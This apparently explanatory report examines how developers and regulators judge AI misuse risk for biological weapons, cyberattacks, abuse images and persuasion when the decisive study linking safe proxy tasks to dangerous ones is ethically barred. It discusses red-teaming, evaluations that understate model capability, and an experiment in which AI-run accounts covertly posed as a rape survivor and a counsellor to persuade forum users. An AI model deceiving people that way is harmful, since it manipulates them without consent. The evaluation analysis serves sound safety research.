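# Deciding cautiously about AI misuse risk when the decisive study cannot ethically be run

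## How a claim about misuse risk is built, and which study is missing

AI misuse risk is the risk that someone uses an AI model to do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems or manipulating people on a large scale. Developers of the most capable models test for this risk before release, and governments have begun to supervise the testing. Because the tests must themselves be safe, nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon with a model's help and count how many succeed. Developers and regulators instead base their decisions on evidence from harmless tasks.

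Suppose a developer's new model answers written biology test questions about laboratory problems roughly as well as trained biologists do. The developer must choose whether to release the model to everyone, release it with filters on dangerous topics, give access only to researchers it has vetted, or withhold it. The decision owner is the named person or body that approves this choice and answers for it. Most users would be students, doctors and scientists, but a few people might try to misuse the model.

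The choice rests on a target claim, a statement that goes well beyond any test score, such as that the model does not make a mass-casualty attack materially more likely. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains a real example. Under this policy, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

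A target claim is indefinite without a threat model, which specifies who would misuse the model, with what skills and resources, by what steps and to what harm. Anthropic works with two threat models in this area. One concerns individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree and weapons of a known kind. The other concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop something new and would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could help the first group a great deal even if it were nearly useless to the second, whose members already have more expertise than it can provide.

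A proxy task is a safe task that evaluators give a model in place of a dangerous one. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests with proxy tasks on every covered model. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may be dangerous. It can then check the results with slower work, such as probing by experts or laboratory studies by outsiders.

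Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve with the model compared with what they could achieve using other available tools. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people who have only ordinary resources such as search engines and documentation. U = 1 means the model gives no help, and U = 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has turned people who posed no threat into people who do. The ratio leaves out the absolute level of performance, which a decision owner should also consider. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5.

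How helpful a model appears also depends heavily on what counts as "other available tools". OpenAI's biology threshold compares a new model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Either baseline will usually make a new model look more helpful than a comparison with the models people can already use. Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials in which people work with or without AI. According to the paper, the research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

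A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring, vetted access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. OpenAI places its High threshold for biology at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat. It must not deploy a model beyond that point until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, announces Astra as the first model at the next level up, called Critical. The company judged that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

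Note that OpenAI and Anthropic both word their biology thresholds in terms of the dangerous task, while the tests use safe ones. To say that a model has or has not crossed such a threshold is therefore already to make a claim about something nobody has tested. (Developers sometimes switch safeguards on as a precaution before they have settled the question.)

### From a test score to harm

An argument from the biology tests to the target claim runs through four links.

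| Link | What could measure it | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test score → what people achieve with the model on a safe task | Randomised trials with volunteers | Yes |
| Safe task → dangerous task, for the people in the threat model | A bridge study | No, where law or research ethics bars the dangerous task |
| Ability at the dangerous task → an attempt | Misuse reports, crime records, intelligence | Partly, and after the fact |
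| Attempt → harm | Past attacks, exercises, simulations | Partly, and seldom for mass-casualty attacks |

For the first link, researchers can give some volunteers the model and others ordinary tools, as the research group Active Site did with novices in a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition reveals cases where the person merely passes on the model's answer. Because these trials take months and new models arrive faster than that, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Human trials could then be saved for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. This would be useful, but even a perfect regression would only predict uplift on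 the kinds of safe task used in the trials.

Evidence about attempts and harm comes from real incidents, not experiments. Where attacks are small and frequent, as in online fraud, analysts can at least look for a change after a new tool appears. Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence about whether a model has changed how likely they are.

The links also depend on one another. A person who expects to succeed is more likely to try, so uplift at the dangerous task can raise the number of attempts as well as the success rate. An analyst who estimates the success rate of people who have a model's help, but takes the number of attempts from before the model existed, will underestimate the risk.

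### What a bridge study would measure

A bridge study would measure the second link. Researchers would recruit people who match the threat model in skill and resources, give some of them the model and the rest ordinary tools, and have everyone attempt both the safe task and the dangerous one. They could then estimate how well performance on the safe task predicts performance on the dangerous task, and whether the model's uplift is larger, smaller or the same on the dangerous task. This study cannot ethically be run for a mass-casualty weapon, because a participant who succeeded would have made the weapon. Substitute evidence is what permitted studies and observation can offer instead.

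Who does the task matters as much as the task itself. A trial volunteer works openly for a fixed number of weeks, with materials someone else has paid for, while an attacker has to hide but may have years. Either might get more out of a model, so a trial could overestimate or underestimate how much the model would help an attacker, and by an unknown amount.

Several kinds of study can be mistaken for a bridge study. On a benchmark, evaluators score the model's own answers, with no human user and nothing dangerous at stake. In a red-team exercise, specialists try to make the model produce harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end once the harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it, and that red teams rarely check what a motivated person could do with a search engine. A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether its result holds.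 Ten successful replications of a safe-task trial would greatly strengthen the evidence for the first link but would not reduce the uncertainty about the second.

The term "bridging study" is borrowed loosely from drug regulation, where it means an additional trial in a new region or population that lets a regulator extrapolate from trials conducted elsewhere. The drug stays the same while the people change, and a company can lawfully run the trial. In the AI case the task changes too, and that change makes the study impermissible.

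AI researchers mostly use other terms for this gap. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses "proxy task validity" for whether the proxy is a good measure of the dangerous task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* divides the question into construct validity, which is whether an outcome measure captures the ability of interest or only something easy to score, and external validity, which is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. A bridge study would test both at once, for one pair of tasks and one kind of person. The guidelines also advise readers to treat any single trial as information about one configuration of people, task and model. This is good advice, because a single safe-task trial can settle little about an attack.

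### When a failed proxy is reassuring

If the model in the opening example had done badly on its tests, evaluators would like to conclude that it cannot help with the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart state that evaluators may conclude this only if success at the safe proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. Failure at the proxy would then rule out success at the real task, because anyone who could do the real task could also do the proxy.

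The chance of success at the dangerous task is the chance of succeeding at both tasks plus the chance of succeeding at the dangerous task while failing the proxy. If success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, the second term is zero. The chance of success at the dangerous task can then be no higher than the chance of success at the proxy, which evaluators can measure. Without that condition, the second term could be anything, and evaluators can't learn its size from the proxy.

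An alternative route makes the second term positive. A company might test whether a model could help an intruder into a hospital's network by checking whether it can find unknown flaws in the network's software. Even if the model fails every time, an intruder could still ask it to draft a convincing message to an administrator, receive a password in reply and log in. This intruder doesn't need a software flaw, so the failures don't show that the model couldn't help. Evaluators could cover this second route by adding a test for persuasive messages. Whether they find a third depends on how good their threat model is, so Barnett and Thiergart ask that evaluators understand the routes to harm at least as well as attackers do.

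They think this may be achievable for misuse, since the attackers are human and domain experts can try to think as they would. They are more doubtful when the attackers include well-resourced states. Necessity also has to hold for the person and the model together. A model that fails a test on its own may lack one skill that the user has, so its failure is weaker evidence than failure in a trial where people use the model.

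A failed proxy can also mislead, even where necessity holds, if the model could have passed but the evaluators did not get it to. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but never an upper limit.

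OpenAI partly agrees. Its framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, and calls for evaluators to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available. These measures give evaluators an advantage over an attacker who has only the monitored public product, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that such an advantage could in principle justify the inference for misuse. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. It also doesn't help with the alternative route, because if evaluators test the wrong task, getting the model's best possible performance on it doesn't correct that mistake.

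### Why a passed proxy does not prove danger

The model in the example passed, but its developer cannot conclude from this that it is dangerous, since a task can be necessary for an attack without being sufficient. Someone who knows the answer to a written laboratory question may still lack the practical skill, materials, time and secrecy to carry the work through. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set can be expected to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but that real attacks are not drawn from that set. They add that a test can also understate the risk, because a real setting may let an attacker do better than the test allowed.

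Even if a model can do the dangerous task, the risk also depends on whether attackers adopt it and how much damage follows if they do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this point about cyber risk in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, arguing that evaluators keep measuring capability and calling the result risk. They say adoption depends on whether the tool cuts costs, lets attackers reach many more victims, removes the need for expertise or helps them get past defences.

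Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, and in theory the technology meets most of the conditions for adoption. Yet in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing over 2022. An industry group that counts attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. If that is right, access to cheap web addresses limited the criminals more than the ability to write well did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some fraudsters write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of whether a model can write fluent, convincing emails would measure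 the wrong skill for that kind of fraud.

They note that slow adoption could explain the same figures, and their paper dates from January 2025. Models have become far more capable at cyber tasks since then, as Astra's designation indicates, so phishing counts for 2023 shouldn't reassure anyone about today's cyber risk. The distinction between ability, adoption and damage still holds, but it is less reassuring for mass-casualty attacks than for fraud. Slow or partial adoption among thousands of criminals keeps total losses down, whereas a single adopter may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

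### Testing one safe task against another

If researchers cannot test the dangerous task, they might still learn which proxies to trust by checking how well they predict performance on other safe tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a detailed version of this check. They would describe every task by a list of features and compute an index of how similar any two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict performance on tasks within a set range of similarity before anyone extended its results to less similar tasks. They suggest requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, measured here on data not used to fit the prediction, so a proxy could meet this threshold and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

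In their sample implementation, they describe each task with 18 numbers: four for the thinking it demands, six for fields of knowledge, four for resources and four for risk, such as how detectable and reversible the consequences are. A weighted formula turns the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score, and a logistic curve turns that score into a probability that the proxy is valid. For one pair of biosecurity tasks, they get a similarity of 0.78 and a probability of 0.88.

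Vaccaro and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and say that the features, weights and curve all still need data. The figures should be read that way, because the assumed curve gives even a proxy with zero similarity a 0.68 probability of counting as valid. Doubling all the weights halves the similarity score, so the score has no fixed scale yet. The threshold also differs between the main text and the appendix, where they require a correlation of 0.25. That is an R² of about 0.06, a quarter of the figure in the main text.

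More work could fix all of these problems, but not the first step of the validation protocol, which requires researchers to measure uplift on both the proxy and its target for many pairs of tasks. When they are not allowed to attempt the target, they cannot measure uplift on it. They can validate proxies against permitted tasks that are increasingly similar to the target, but they then have to extrapolate to the target itself.

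The extrapolation is also awkward because the features that make a proxy safe also make it different from its target. In the biosecurity pair, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on every feature of thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four risk features. Even in that pair, the target is a written plan, not a weapon. The index may well prove good at ruling out bad proxies, since we have little reason to trust a test to predict an attack if it cannot predict performance on a similar harmless task. But passing would not show that a proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task.

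### Who decides

Someone has to decide even though the second link has not been measured. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting deployment plans. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. These rules come from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

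Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. It cannot block a decision by withholding its view. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse the decision.

These arrangements have been changing since the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of OpenAI's preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier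 AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company adds in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This is looser than the 2025 text, which has the group review every deployment in scope, though a blog post is a poor guide to a policy's exact wording.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer does not need a licence to release a general-purpose model, so the company makes the first decision. The European Commission supervises these developers and can later decide whether a release may stand. It can demand information, require measures against a systemic risk and, if necessary,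 restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

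## When a study is ethically barred and when it is only difficult

When a regulator asks why nobody has measured the step from safe tasks to dangerous ones, a developer may reply that the study would be unethical. For a mass-casualty weapon this is true. But a developer could say the same about a study that was merely slow or expensive, and a decision owner needs to tell the two apart. Evidence of this kind is usually missing for one or more of four reasons:

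- The study would endanger people who cannot consent to it.
- It would break the law.
- Its results would be an information hazard, meaning that publishing them could cause harm even though they are true.
- It would be slow, costly or hard to staff.

An information hazard is usually a reason to limit who reads a study's results, not a reason to leave the study undone. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, trials of how AI changes what people can do. Three of the 16 studies discussed were unlikely ever to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons. These reasons deserve different treatment, since protecting a company's commercial secrets does nothing to protect the public. A regulator could in principle still read all three studies. Secrecy doesn't help, though, if the hazard lies in what the volunteers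 learn. A trial that taught fifty people to make a weapon would send them home with that knowledge, even if the researchers kept the paper secret.

### Studies that are only difficult

Active Site's laboratory trial illustrates the practical obstacles. The organisers recruited 153 novices to work on basic laboratory tasks, with or without language models, over eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new leading models came out while it was running. One of the organisers says the main barrier to more such trials is talent rather than cost, especially people who can run the operations. The same organiser estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive.

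Training and hiring more people would end a shortage of staff. The organiser proposes dedicated teams that would run perhaps two trials a year, either funded jointly by AI companies or run by government institutes. Once a trial has its volunteers, adding another model is straightforward.

Small samples are a similar problem. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed public studies of harmful tasks, including one with 24 participants, eight in each condition, and another with 30, ten in each. They want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and research ethics does not limit a safe-task trial to eight people per group.

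Paskov and colleagues distinguish people who are expensive to recruit from people whom researchers cannot directly recruit at all. One expert they interviewed studied AI in legal work and used law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. A bigger budget would solve that problem. But neither a bigger budget nor a change in the law would bring in real attackers, so even a lawful bridge study would have to use stand-ins.

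When a study is only difficult, its absence is partly a choice, often made by the company that wants to release the model. If the absence counted as an excuse, the company would gain by not paying for the study. The decision owner can instead ask for the study, take precautions in the meantime and set an exit condition, which is a result or date, stated in advance, that would lead them to relax, tighten or reconsider the precautions. When a study is barred, its results will never arrive, so a precaution meant to last until then would be permanent, and a release due for review only then would never be reviewed. The decision owner therefore needs a rule that works without the study.

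Difficulty can still justify deciding before a trial is finished. The Active Site organiser accepts that a trial for every release is probably infeasible, and that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. This reasoning doesn't apply once the developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

### The ethical argument, premise by premise

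Vaccaro and colleagues mention "serious ethical constraints" on live trials of malicious tasks but do not set out the argument. For a mass-casualty weapon, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers must not impose a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Participants can consent to risks to themselves, but not to risks to anyone else.
3. The value of the knowledge does not offset a possible catastrophe.
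4. The bridge study would create a serious risk of catastrophe for outsiders.
5. Researchers must therefore not run it.

A ban on imposing any risk without consent would rule out a lot of accepted research. Some laboratories study lethal viruses in the middle of cities, and companies test driverless cars on public roads, without the consent of neighbours or pedestrians. Regulators allow this because they judge the risk to outsiders to be small. So the ban can cover only serious risks, and applying it requires someone to estimate how likely and how bad the harm is.

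Ethics boards may not be the ones to bar a dangerous study. Under US federal rules on research with human subjects, boards concentrate on risks to the participants and are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A study could treat its volunteers well and still endanger other people, so the objection might have to come from a biosafety committee, a funder or the law.

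The premise about consent is hard to deny. A volunteer can accept the risk of infection for herself, but not for the people she sits next to on a train. The best reply is that governments often accept risks for their citizens, for instance when they license a nuclear power station. That is a reasonable substitute for individual consent if the harm would stay inside the country and voters can remove the government. But a pandemic would cross borders, and no government can accept that risk for the rest of the world.

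The claim about the value of knowledge is the most open to challenge. If a study with a tiny chance of causing a disaster would prevent a much likelier one, refusing to run it could cost lives. However, a decision owner who can simply take precautions gains less from the study than one might expect. Let C be the cost of precautions that work, d the probability that the model is dangerous, and L the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without precautions, where L is larger than C. Without the study, the decision owner chooses the cheaper of C and dL. A perfect study would let her pay for precautions only if the model really is dangerous, at an expected cost of dC. The study therefore saves

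min(C, dL) − dC ≤ (1 − d)C.

So even a perfect study is worth less than the cost of the precautions it might show to be unnecessary. Suppose the precautions cost $1 billion, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and we value the harm of a catastrophe at $10 trillion. The study could save at most $0.9 billion on average, so it would be worth running only if its chance of causing the catastrophe were below about 1 in 11,000.

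These figures are invented, and the result assumes that the study informs a single release and that precautions remove the danger. If the study informed many releases, C would have to include the precautions for all of them. If safeguards sometimes fail, or if a competitor's model leaves the danger in place, the knowledge could be worth more. The premise is therefore fairly secure for one company with good safeguards, and less so for a whole industry with poor ones. For such an industry, the case against the study has to rest more on the law, or on the moral view that nobody may risk strangers' lives for the general good.

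### Could a secure state laboratory run the study?

Governments already keep dangerous pathogens in guarded laboratories with vetted staff. A government might say that its laboratory could reduce the risk to outsiders to an acceptable level. If so, the argument's fourth premise would fail. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a related proposal in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, urging Congress to fund controlled biological facilities and secure cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practising attacks. He also thinks that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises, and that they should not do so after the containment failures of 2026.

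A secure laboratory could do more than most universities, but it would struggle to run the bridge study. The most discussed threat model concerns novices, but the laboratory's staff are experts, so it would have to bring in untrained people and let them learn to make a weapon. Other governments might also suspect a weapons programme and respond with one of their own.

Project Bacchus is a partial precedent. Around 1999 and 2000, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a small team try to set up a biological production plant from commercially available equipment without attracting attention. The team succeeded, but even in this secret military project the task was a proxy, producing a harmless substitute for anthrax.

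### A bar on one design is not a bar on the question

Researchers who cannot run a bridge study can still gather other evidence about the risk. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, which lets researchers compare people who have a tool with people who are still waiting for it. Similarly, US drug regulators have an Animal Rule, which allows animal studies to stand in for human trials that would be unethical.

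The alternatives need the same scrutiny. If a company gave half the country a dangerous model without safeguards and counted the attacks, it would impose much the same kind of risk as the barred study, but on far more people. A university would be very unlikely to get approval for this design, yet a company needs no research-ethics approval to release a model commercially. The cases differ in that the company doesn't ask its customers to attempt an attack. Still, anyone who accepts the argument against the bridge study should be uneasy about releasing a model and waiting to see what happens.

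### Making a real pathogen

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce or acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine.

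A government might argue that measuring AI risk is also a protective purpose. That argument could perhaps justify limited work with a pathogen, but it is a much weaker defence of a finished weapon, and a state that relied on it would give every other state the same excuse. The convention binds governments and requires them to prohibit these activities within their territory, so individuals and companies cannot avoid it by working privately.

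National controls on dangerous agents work more like a licence. American laboratories that hold listed pathogens or toxins must register with the federal government, which also vets each person who has access. British laboratories must notify the government of their holdings, and the police can require better security. A registered laboratory may therefore lawfully do work that would be a crime in an unregistered one. But these controls are meant to keep out untrained and unvetted people, and a trial of novice uplift would need such people as participants.

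### Attacking live infrastructure

Breaking into a hospital's network without permission is a crime in most countries, and even a tester who only wants to look around may disable something patients need. But the owner can remove much of the legal obstacle by giving permission. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, even requires some financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years.

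Evaluators could use such an arrangement to see whether people with a model's help get into a real network more often than people without it. They would have to stop before doing damage, because the owner's permission doesn't cover the patients or customers who would suffer from a shutdown. They could study the damage on a replica, but this protects outsiders only if the replica is properly isolated, a condition OpenAI's test environment failed to meet in July 2026. Still, evaluators can get much closer to the dangerous task in cybersecurity than in biology.

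### Testing for child sexual abuse images

British law makes it a crime to create an indecent image of a child, including with AI. People testing a model's safeguards could therefore face prosecution for illegal images they created during a test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a record of the House of Lords debate of 27 November 2025. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) reports that, as a result, developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a remedy had worked.

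Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations may set conditions, allow an authorisation to be suspended or withdrawn, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

The section took effect on 29 June 2026, but it only creates a power to make regulations. A tester gains the defence once ministers have made those regulations with Parliament's approval and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. A developer who began testing in reliance on the Act alone could still commit a crime. The defence is also limited to offences concerning obscene, abusive or intimate material, so it would not cover testing for weapons or hacking.

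An authorised test for this harm would come close to being a bridge study. The dangerous output is the image itself, so a tester can check directly whether the model will produce one and hardly needs a proxy. Supervisors can also keep the image from spreading. Parliament could therefore remove the main obstacle by changing the law, whereas repealing every law on biological weapons would not reduce the danger to outsiders.

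### Covert persuasion

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's users did not know about the experiment, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards.

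A university ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. When the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. This defense again relied on the value of knowledge, though nobody had asked the people involved. The researchers later decided not to publish.

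The people at risk here were the participants, rather than outsiders as in the weapons case, so consent could have solved most of the problem. Researchers can ask volunteers to join a study of online debate, show them human and AI arguments without saying which is which, and explain everything at the end. OpenAI had already used posts from the same forum in a closed test, in which human testers rated the replies. People who know they are in a study may be more guarded, so such a study could underestimate how persuasive a model is in ordinary use. Still, the gap between this kind of study and ordinary use is much smaller than the gap between a safe laboratory task and a weapon.

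### How to check a claim that a study is barred

Anyone who says a study cannot be run should be able to state its exact design, what bars it and for whom, and whether a change in the law, the setting or the design would lift the bar.

| Design | What bars it | For whom | What could lift the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers make a mass-casualty biological weapon | Danger to outsiders; weapons law | Nearly every state, and everyone in it | Only a different task |
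| Testers attack a live hospital network until it fails | Danger to patients; computer-crime law | Everyone, including testers the owner has hired | Stopping before damage, with permission; an isolated replica |
| Testers in the UK try to make a model produce child abuse images | Criminal law | Anyone without a legal defence | Regulations and an authorisation under the 2026 Act |
| Researchers secretly persuade forum users | Research ethics; the forum's rules | Researchers | Consent to a study of persuasion, with an explanation afterwards |
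| Several hundred novices attempt safe laboratory tasks | Nothing | Nobody | Not needed: the study lacks only staff, time and money |

The answers can also differ between two versions of what looks like a single study. For example, Anthropic has a threat model in which a well-funded team wants to develop a new kind of weapon. Asking specialists to design one is barred, because the design would be an information hazard even if nobody built it, and weapons law covers development as well as production. But specialists could work on a harmless design problem of similar difficulty, with and without the AI model. The Active Site organiser expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder than trials with novices, because such teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. He or she still considers them feasible and wants pilots to begin now. A developer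 that doesn't run the harmless study would therefore need a reason other than ethics.

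## What the permitted studies have measured

Researchers have already run many of the studies that law and ethics allow, mostly in biology. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* sorts the evidence on biological misuse into four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, for example that a model which helps programmers may also help people in a laboratory
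2. Tests of the model itself, such as benchmarks or long questioning by experts
3. Real-world uplift studies, in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model
4. Incidents and near misses

SecureBio, a non-profit that builds model tests, defends them as cheap, repeatable and reassuring when a model does badly despite the evaluators' best efforts. But the research group METR (2026), which helped run the Active Site trial, points out that models beat most benchmarks within months, after which evaluators need a new one.

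The ranking reflects how convincing each kind of evidence is, not how much of the argument it covers. Even the largest trial measures only how a model changes people's performance on safe tasks. Only incidents involve real attackers, and SecureBio doubts that even incidents would settle the matter. It expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed alone, so investigators would struggle to prove that the model's help was decisive. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself.

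### High scores on virology tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts by early 2025, according to METR. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55% to 61% for later models working alone, and 28% for novices working with language models.

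The novices' score comes from a study that Scale AI ran with SecureBio and university researchers. Novices with models consistently beat novices who had only internet search, and on several benchmarks beat trained experts. This is good evidence of uplift on written tasks. But on the virology test, the novices with models scored only about half what the best models scored alone. Part of that gap may be because the novices used older models. The rest would be because people don't make full use of a model's ability, for instance when they ask the wrong question or prefer their own wrong answer to the model's right one.

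Some benchmarks are also much closer to laboratory work than others. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research institute Epoch AI judged in 2025 that the virology test was far more informative than two other common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench's designers made some of its questions by inserting errors into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct versions. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

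Epoch AI trusts a low score on these tests more than a high one. But by the time of its analysis, models had outscored human experts on nearly all the published benchmarks, so the tests could no longer offer much reassurance. Sceptics could still object that nobody had tested manual skill or access to a laboratory, and testing manual skill would require people to do laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

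*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

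The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If two more people with models had completed all three tasks, the group with models would have had the higher success rate.

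So few people finished that the trial could not tell a modest effect from none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw without models, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, at least under these conditions, because a fivefold gain would have meant that about 25 people with models finished, and only four did.

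Other measures were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

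The figure of 2.62 applies to an average laboratory task, under trial conditions, with models that companies have since replaced, and even then the interval leaves a small chance of a larger uplift. It is therefore not a ceiling on uplift, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they came in. The table gives the median predictions for completing the core tasks.

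| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do without AI, and they expected models to help much more than they did. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they expected the smallest relative gain, about 1.3 times, which is close to the estimate for the core sequence. There were only 17 virologists, so this match could easily be luck.

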